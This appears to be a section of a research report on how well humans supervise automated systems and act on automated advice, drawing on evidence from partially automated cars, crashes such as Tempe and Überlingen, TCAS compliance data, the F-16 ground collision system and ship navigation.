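With forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking, the driver drives until the moment of danger. If either system misses an obstacle, the driver is about as ready to respond as they would have been without it. Partial automation (SAE Level 2) drives continuously, so when it misses an obstacle, the driver may not have steered or braked for half an hour.

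Insurance claims in the United States give stronger evidence of a benefit from warnings and emergency braking than from partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) reports findings from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses these claims. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 per cent lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking, and 13 per cent lower for 2013–17 BMWs and Minis with the same features. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the reduction was 25 per cent for the BMWs and Minis but no larger for the Nissans. Partial automation, which adds lane centring, brought no further statistically significant reduction in either group.

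Insurance claims include many low-speed collisions on streets where few people use partial automation, and these could hide a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. Nissan Rogues with warning and emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer.

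Cicchino's comparison of road types suggests that partial automation did not cause the extra reduction. It was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have the system on, and below 37 mph the Nissan's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The extra reduction was greatest in the dark, possibly because the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. In the BMWs, where she could compare only lane-departure crashes, partial automation made no significant difference.

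These studies give little support to the idea that moving from a car that warns to one that drives under supervision improves safety. They also do not show that partial automation is dangerous. Neither HLDI nor Cicchino could tell whether a system was on when a car crashed, and newer systems may do better. The results are weaker evidence for advice than they seem, because the cars had both warnings and emergency braking, and some of the benefit must come from brakes that work even if the driver ignores the warning.

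### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes, and then that vehicle swerved around either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven had their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it did.

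In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. The researchers tried much harder to keep these drivers engaged. Drivers got reminders to look ahead when their eyes strayed. Sixty had taken classroom training on the car's limits, including that it would not brake for certain obstacles, and 30 of those had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it.

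The catch rate was 72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 61 to 81 per cent), within the range for catching wrong advice in laboratory studies. The misses seem to have a different cause, though. Laboratory participants often failed to look at the evidence or take it in, whereas many of these drivers saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. The obstacle came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared about three seconds ahead. Drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no earlier than the others and crashed about as often. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95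 per cent of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have been explaining a crash. They also worked for the carmaker and knew that they were on a test track. Two of the five who hit the rubbish bag in the second experiment said that they had decided not to intervene. No group drove the route by hand, so it is unclear how many of these people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car.

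An early failure did not seem to make drivers more careful in the second track experiment, although it had done so for the students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Halfway through the track experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag, about the same share as among the drivers who had seen no failure. But the car steered itself back if the driver did not intervene, which may have taught some drivers that it would correct its own mistakes.

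### How long does a driver need to take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control after an alert or a critical event. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. Means in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

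Much of that range comes from how urgent the situation was, because people who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time is therefore not always a sign of a slow driver. Other differences are harder to explain away:

- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average.
- Having the eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.
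- A second takeover in the same experiment was a full second faster than the first.
- An alert to take over saved 0.58 seconds compared with no alert.

The third figure suggests that the overall average underestimates how long real drivers would take, since most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, while a driver on the road may go months before the first failure. Almost all of the studies also used simulators. More importantly, takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so it does not show whether the driver then did the right thing. The mean also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

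Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covers 51 studies and associates alerts with a much larger reduction, of about 65 per cent. But a car can alert the driver only when it has detected its own difficulty. In the Volvo experiments it had not, and the drivers received no alert. According to Chalmers, the Swedish university where Pipkorn did her research, her study on a public motorway found that a request to take over can also draw drivers' eyes away from the road.

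### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

The best-documented failure of human supervision on the road happened in Tempe, where an automated Volvo that Uber was testing at night struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A trained employee was supervising the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

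The operator had completed Uber's three-week training course, which included closed-track exercises with dummies that moved into the road. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber required operators to hover their hands over the wheel and forbade them to use phones. Until the autumn of 2017, it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

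A television programme streamed on the operator's phone throughout the trip that ended in the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert for the crash itself came too late to help.

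| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
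| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

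Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the emergency and act. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking in automated mode, because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, those systems avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

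NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. In the Level 2 conditions that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, mean takeover times averaged 2.1 seconds, slightly longer than the low end of that range. Some attentive drivers might therefore have braked too late to stop, but they would probably have hit her at a lower speed.

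The board found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reason to know about the problem, because in the 11 months to February 2018 it had identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It had cameras pointing at all of them, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

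One crash is too little evidence to estimate how often operators catch an automated car's mistakes, and Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. The Tempe crash shows that training operators, giving them a clear rule and paying them to watch are not enough by themselves. It also quite closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame when a system they only partly control fails. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

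### Tesla's Autopilot under investigation and in court

Tesla's Autopilot gave ordinary customers the same task of supervising an automated car. The NTSB found that driver inattention and over-reliance on the automation had helped cause two crashes of Teslas using Level 2 automation, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed a much larger investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or other obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers wide latitude but only weakly checked that they were engaged, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could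 do.

These figures show that drivers missed errors they could have caught, but they don't show how often. There is rarely a crash report when a driver brakes in time, so nobody outside Tesla can count the errors that drivers caught. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more alerts through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

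Other carmakers besides Tesla also had weak safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated only a Lexus system acceptable and two others marginal. It rated systems from Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla, among others, as poor. Many carmakers now use cameras to check where drivers are looking. The Volvo experiments suggest that this will help with distraction but less with misplaced expectations.

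In one such crash, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a driver using Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her companion. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67 per cent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

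The Benavides verdict weakens the claim that responsibility stays clear as long as a person is in charge, although it is not a scientific finding about Autopilot. The jurors held the driver mainly responsible but also put some of the blame on the manufacturer. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* gives a reason to shift more blame away from the driver in some cases, because a driver who has lost track of the traffic needs time to regain awareness, and a sudden failure may not leave enough. Benavides is a weaker example of this than the Volvo experiments, since the driver chose to look away.

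Supervised systems now operate on city streets as well as motorways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles junctions and traffic lights, but the driver must watch it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. This system is arguably harder to supervise than a motorway system, because a driver who sees a red light has only moments to judge whether the car will stop.

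### What UN rules require of the driver

Many countries, including Japan, the UK and those in the EU, approve cars under UN regulations, which treat driver assistance and automated driving separately. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the older steering rules require a car to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30. Their results cast doubt on checking for hands on the wheel as a test of supervision, although a comparison of 30 drivers with 46 could have missed a modest benefit.

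UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers newer driver assistance. It keeps the driver responsible and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, including visually. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane and do not need the driver to watch the road. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it must issue a request, keep driving safely in the meantime, and stop if nobody responds. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. Under Regulation 157, the driver therefore has to respond to a request, which people do fairly well, rather than notice an error unaided.

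### Google's decision to leave customers out of it

Google saw drivers stop supervising automated cars before most carmakers did. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they watched the road at all times, and told them that cameras would be recording. The employees promised to pay attention, but many soon stopped. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was doing 65 mph. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's sister company Waymo, said in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up. Google abandoned the motorway assistant and set out to build a car that would not need its passenger to supervise it.

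The case for skipping the supervised stage rests on Endsley's automation conundrum, which is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less ready people are to take over from it. A car that needs help only once a year still depends on its driver, who will probably be doing something else at that moment. Google's trial was informal and had no comparison group, but drivers in the first Volvo experiment behaved in much the same way within half an hour.

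Google still needed people to supervise its cars while the software was immature. Waymo used trained safety drivers for years before it opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and it still uses them when it tests in new places. Other developers, including Uber, also used safety drivers. Google did, however, reject asking customers to supervise. A safety driver can work short shifts, with a colleague in the next seat and a manager who checks the recordings, but a carmaker cannot require any of this of a commuter. The Tempe crash shows how quickly supervision by safety drivers deteriorates when the employer drops these protections.

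Waymo's results since then are the strongest evidence that a company can reach full automation without a supervised consumer product. By its own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over an earlier 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers.

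Waymo helped produce both comparisons, and both depend on how the researchers estimated the rate for human drivers. But outsiders can check Waymo's crash count, because NHTSA requires companies to file crash reports and these are public. Deaths are so rare that far more miles are needed to establish whether the cars prevent them. Waymo's cars also make errors with no driver on board to catch them. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars drove past stopped school buses.

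Not every company that removed the human supervisor succeeded. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. An attentive driver would probably have kept the car still. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

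Tesla has taken the route that Google rejected, using customers' supervised driving to develop software that will later drive alone. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board. Unlike Waymo, Tesla has not published a comparison with human drivers that outsiders can check, and it asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports confidential. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the supervised miles had shown that the cars were ready.

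Aurora, which develops automated lorries, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. Aurora insisted that its system did not need this observer, who was not there to drive.

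## What does aviation show about pilots, controllers and automated advice?

Airliners have carried automated collision-avoidance advisers since the 1990s, so aviation has decades of experience with advice that reaches pilots seconds before a possible collision. In the 1998 experiment, airline pilots acted on a false fire message, but with real collision warnings, the better documented problem is that pilots follow good advice late, weakly or not at all.

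### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each one could come dangerously close. It first prepares the pilots with a spoken "traffic, traffic". If the aircraft keep converging, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would be closest. The advisory is an instruction about vertical speed, such as to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

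*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes the pilot response that the international standard assumes. The pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of gravity, which changes its vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute each second. From level flight, reaching the usual climb of 1,500 feet per minute takes another 1,500 / 483 ≈ 3.1 seconds, so the whole response takes about eight seconds. A pilot can't respond that quickly and also check TCAS's calculation.

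### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening, a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling both, because his employer had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. He noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. This timeline draws on the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004) and an account by the journalist Learmount.

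| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew keeps descending | TCAS: "descend"; the crew starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tells Zurich about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
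| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit recording, which the BFU reproduces in an appendix, one of them says "It says 'climb'" and another answers "He is guiding us down".

This was a false override, but the crew had a controller on the radio whose job was to keep aircraft apart, and he didn't know what TCAS had advised. The rules did not settle whether the crew should follow the controller or TCAS. BFU found the regulations and manuals on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", and listed this among the causes.

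According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities decided after the accident that TCAS takes precedence over the controller. Pilots may still refuse an advisory that they believe would endanger the aircraft. Otherwise they are expected to follow it without weighing it against other information. TCAS is therefore advisory in that nothing happens unless a pilot acts, but the pilot has little left to decide.

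Years of use also exposed faults in TCAS itself. It was too slow to reverse its instructions when one of the two aircraft did the opposite of what the system advised, as the Tupolev did. Some pilots also misunderstood the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant they should climb or descend more slowly, and climbed or descended faster instead. The later version 7.1 improved the reversals and replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". This supports the premise that operating a system produces useful data, although some of the data came from accidents and near misses.

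### How often do pilots follow the advice?

Michalski and Drozdowski searched 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years, so few pilots can learn the response from experience.

Researchers compared each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after a TCAS advisory with what the advisory required. They used two methods, one that followed the industry's guidance strictly and one that allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on acceleration.

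| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | With allowance for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No such category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method's 34 per cent became the best-known result. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers (IFATCA) and pilots, gives it as the share of advisories in which pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. That is probably far too high. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a typical rate in the data, when TCAS advises it to level off. Even if the pilot responds exactly as the standard assumes, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds later, and the strict method can count this as an opposite response. Most of the pilots counted this way seem to have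 responded slowly or at a normal speed.

Pilots' response to instructions to climb or descend is harder to excuse. They followed no more than about a third of these instructions, by either method and whether Michalski and Drozdowski measured after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Following them also appears to matter. Among aircraft that passed within one nautical mile of each other, the four that followed a "descend" instruction had an average vertical separation of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for two whose response the strict method classed as opposite. These are very few cases, but the difference is in the expected direction.

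The researchers did not investigate why pilots fail to comply. One common explanation is that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and judge for themselves, but compliance was also poor at high altitude, where they are less likely to be able to do so. Real or perceived false alarms may explain some of the non-compliance. About 65 per cent of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS does not account for the pilot's existing plan to level off, so the advice can seem unnecessary.

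Some advisories may have been unnecessary, so the data don't show how often pilots were wrong to override them. The data also can't show how often pilots caught wrong advisories, since nobody identified which ones were wrong. Experience with TCAS is mostly evidence of how well people carry out urgent advice, and much weaker evidence of whether they would notice bad advice.

Crews can also fail to notice that an automated adviser is not giving instructions. Over 14 days, 696 of about 122,000 airline flights (0.6 per cent) spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that announces traffic but gives no instructions. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the screen still shows the surrounding traffic.

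### Why Airbus let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

When TCAS issued an instruction, pilots traditionally had to switch off the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering guidance, and fly by the vertical speed indicator. In HindSight (2008), a Eurocontrol safety magazine, the Airbus engineer Paule Botargues wrote that this technique was unfamiliar and added to the pilots' stress. Airlines had reported that some pilots reacted late, flew opposite to the instruction, or manoeuvred so violently that they injured people in the cabin. Airbus therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot, which can now fly the advised manoeuvre while the pilots watch. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows them how to fly it.

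With the autopilot on, this is supervised automation. Airbus took this step because pilots were the less reliable part of the response, whereas the usual reason for moving from advice to action in a staged introduction is that operators have caught enough of the machine's errors for it to be trusted alone. Airbus's reason is sound only if TCAS's instructions are usually right, because an autopilot carries out a wrong instruction just as it would a correct one.

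SESAR's 2011 *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme, found significant safety gains in simulations if aircraft responded automatically within four seconds, whether half or all of them had the automatic mode. With a faster response, TCAS can also wait longer before it intervenes, and delaying the first advisory by three seconds made the instructions more compatible with air traffic control.

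Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report more mixed results from an experiment in which pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. Automatic responses made full compliance more common, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme also improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

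Pilots appear to accept the automatic mode. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that A350 and A380 crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories. The analysis covered more than 130,000 flights, but advisories are so rare that the percentage is probably based on a small number of them. Pilots could also switch to manual flight at any time. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, asks in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* for a system that lets pilots either leave the manoeuvre to the autopilot or fly it by hand.

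Airlines have been slower than their pilots to accept the AP/FD TCAS function. All new Airbus aircraft have it, but in September 2021 it was available on only 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of the A320 family, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. Some of the other aircraft had the necessary equipment and only needed the function activated.

### The F-16: acting only when the pilot has run out of time

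The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that acts without relying on the pilot to follow advice. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, attributes about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Some of those pilots had lost consciousness in a tight turn and could not have responded to a warning.

The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid hitting the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

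The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interrupt many safe manoeuvres and pilots would turn it off. In flight tests, the developers looked for the point at which an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system waits until that point has passed, about a second and a half before it would be too late. A pilot who has not reacted by then probably isn't going to, so waiting removes most false alarms. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to respond, so it cannot avoid as many.

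The Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014 and by 2019 credited it with saving at least seven pilots. In 2016, for example, it recovered the aircraft of a student who had passed out over Arizona. These claims are more convincing than most counts of prevented accidents, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly hit the ground without it.

Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study published in 2017. The pilots generally trusted the system, but with what the researchers called healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved increased their trust, and they tended to attribute faults to hardware. The researchers found that a display showing that an intervention was near might change how pilots flew. If pilots used the display to judge how low they could fly, the system would no longer be only a last resort.

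Auto GCAS entered service without first spending years advising ordinary pilots, although test pilots had worked on versions of it since the 1980s. The case for skipping the advisory stage is stronger for Auto GCAS than for a system that steers a ship among other ships, because the ground does not move, the manoeuvre is nearly always the same, and the system acts for only a few seconds.

### Controllers prefer advice that resembles their own

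Controllers usually have minutes to resolve a conflict between aircraft, so they have time to reject advice and find another solution. Several solutions may be safe, and controllers prefer different ones. For example, one controller may turn the faster aircraft behind the slower one, while another would turn both.

Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested whether such preferences affect acceptance of automated advice. They first recorded how 16 experienced controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later they showed the controllers the same conflicts in disguised form, with advice that supposedly came from a computer. Some of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster, though they still rejected some of them.

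The method separates the style of the advice from its quality, which ordinary trials of new advisory software cannot do. A low acceptance rate in an ordinary trial may therefore mean only that the software solves problems differently from its users. Some rejections in the study were almost by definition false overrides, because the controller had earlier used the same solution successfully.

Developers could respond by training an adviser to imitate each controller. A later European project, MAHALO, tried using machine learning to personalise advice, with less clear-cut effects on acceptance. Imitation could make errors harder to catch. If an adviser learns a controller's habits, it may also learn their blind spots, and its wrong advice will look like something the controller would have done. The experiment by Hilburn and colleagues can't show how large this danger is, because it did not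 include unsafe advice.

### Machine learning in the cockpit and the tower

TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect. Machine-learning advisers are much newer and mostly help people see. PilotEye, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean with the American avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and show them to the pilot. It could detect aircraft without transponders, which TCAS cannot. The companies sought approval from the US regulator, with EASA taking part in the assessment, but had not obtained it by 2024.

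In 2019, the air traffic company NATS began testing a system from Searidge Technologies at Heathrow. It uses cameras and AI to determine when a landing aircraft has left the runway, which controllers can't see from the tower in low cloud. During the trial, the system monitored real arrivals without advising the controllers. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht has used machine learning in operations to predict aircraft routes, but for traffic planning, where there is more time to correct an error than there would be with a collision warning.

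According to EASA, the industry was still only exploring such assistance in September 2026, so certified products are probably rare, if any exist. There is therefore no long operating record yet of how pilots respond to the errors of a certified machine-learning adviser.

### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. They see this as a possible step towards flying with a single pilot throughout. Dutch and German aerospace researchers assessed for EASA whether the proposal would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

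The study concluded that this "can currently not be demonstrated", in the words of the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by FLYER. It reached a similar conclusion about single-pilot flights. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the unresolved risks include pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

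EASA already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the proposal, the rest would last 120 to 150 minutes. When a problem interrupted the rest in a simulator, crews told Rutten and colleagues that they found it hard to work as a team again. The resting pilot had just woken up and had lost track of the flight. The experiment found no effect of sleepiness on the crews' performance, but earlier research suggests that sleepiness after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In another simulator experiment, most participants struggled to keep to the recovery period. Several considered a fixed period unrealistic, and a captain seemed especially unlikely to sit idle during an emergency.

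These findings do not show that the proposal is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the handover between pilots, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, and they did not meet it.

The good safety record of the two-pilot stage could not settle the question either. Airliners have flown most of the cruise on autopilot for decades, but the statistics may not show when one pilot corrects the other's mistake.

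### Why other sectors may not get the same results

Aviation's experience with TCAS depends on conditions that took decades to build. Most large aircraft carry compatible equipment, and international rules now state whom pilots must obey. The airline association IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* recommends that pilots be trained and understand the risks of a wrong response. Airlines can check responses in recorded flight data, and aircraft transmit their advisories to ground radar, which made the Eurocontrol study possible. A carmaker can't require its customers to practise in a simulator, and a small boat may have no equipment that can coordinate with another vessel's adviser.

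Aviation applies these conditions unevenly. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train for the less common advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of the pilots involved in non-compliance cases reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Incident reporting helps only if people act on the reports in time. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after a controller ordered one of them to descend and TCAS advised it to climb. The captain followed the controller, and the last-second manoeuvre to avoid the other aircraft injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators had not yet published their final report when a controller and TCAS again gave conflicting instructions, this time over Germany, and the resulting collision killed 71 people.

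## What is known about AI advice on ships' bridges?

The evidence on AI advice at sea comes from a few simulator experiments, some surveys, claims by equipment sellers, and accidents with older automation. In one of those accidents, an experienced crew followed a machine's incorrect output for a day and a half. Shipping has no data comparable to the radar data that showed how airline pilots respond to TCAS.

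### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with more than 1,000 passengers. Within an hour, the cable from its GPS antenna separated. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs what followed from the crew's point of view. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, the compass and the speed log. It could not allow for the easterly wind and the current that were pushing the ship off course. The error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour on average. At 22:25 on 10 June, the ship ran aground east of Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. No passengers were injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost the company $7 million.

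The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions. As a safeguard, it kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound an alarm if the two positions differed. But it regularly reset that estimate to the receiver's position, and the receiver labelled its estimated positions the same way as real satellite fixes, so the two positions agreed throughout the voyage. Different manufacturers had built the receiver and the autopilot, and the autopilot's designers had expected invalid data to arrive in a different format.

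The officers had several chances to notice the error:

| When | Evidence | Why it did not alert the officers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, before 13:00 | The receiver gave an alarm that lasted less than a second | It sounded like a wristwatch, probably during the busy departure |
| The next 34 hours | The receiver displayed the codes "DR" and "SOL" | The letters were a sixth the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain |
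| During the voyage | A second radio-navigation receiver stood near the GPS | Officers looked at its figures but plotted only the GPS position on the chart |
| 10 June, 19:20 | The first buoy was the wrong one, about 15 miles from the right one | Its radar echo fell exactly on the expected mark, and sun glare hid the buoy itself |
| 20:42 | Fishing vessels tried to warn the ship by radio | They did not call it by name, and they were outside the range set on its radar |
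| About 21:20 | The second buoy did not appear | The officer assumed that the radar had missed it |
| The last hours | Lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water | The officer was sure that the ship was in the traffic lane |

This was supervised automation without any AI, but an AI adviser could fail in the same way. If it gets the ship's position from a faulty receiver, it will recommend turns that are safe for the wrong position, and the chart display may well show that same position.

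### Did the officers check too little?

The NTSB concluded that the officers had failed to recognise "numerous opportunities" to detect the drift. Lützhöft and Dekker object that this judges the crew by what investigators learned afterwards. They distinguish between information that is available and information that people can observe while they work. The officers did look at the GPS display regularly, but they were checking for a position, which it showed.

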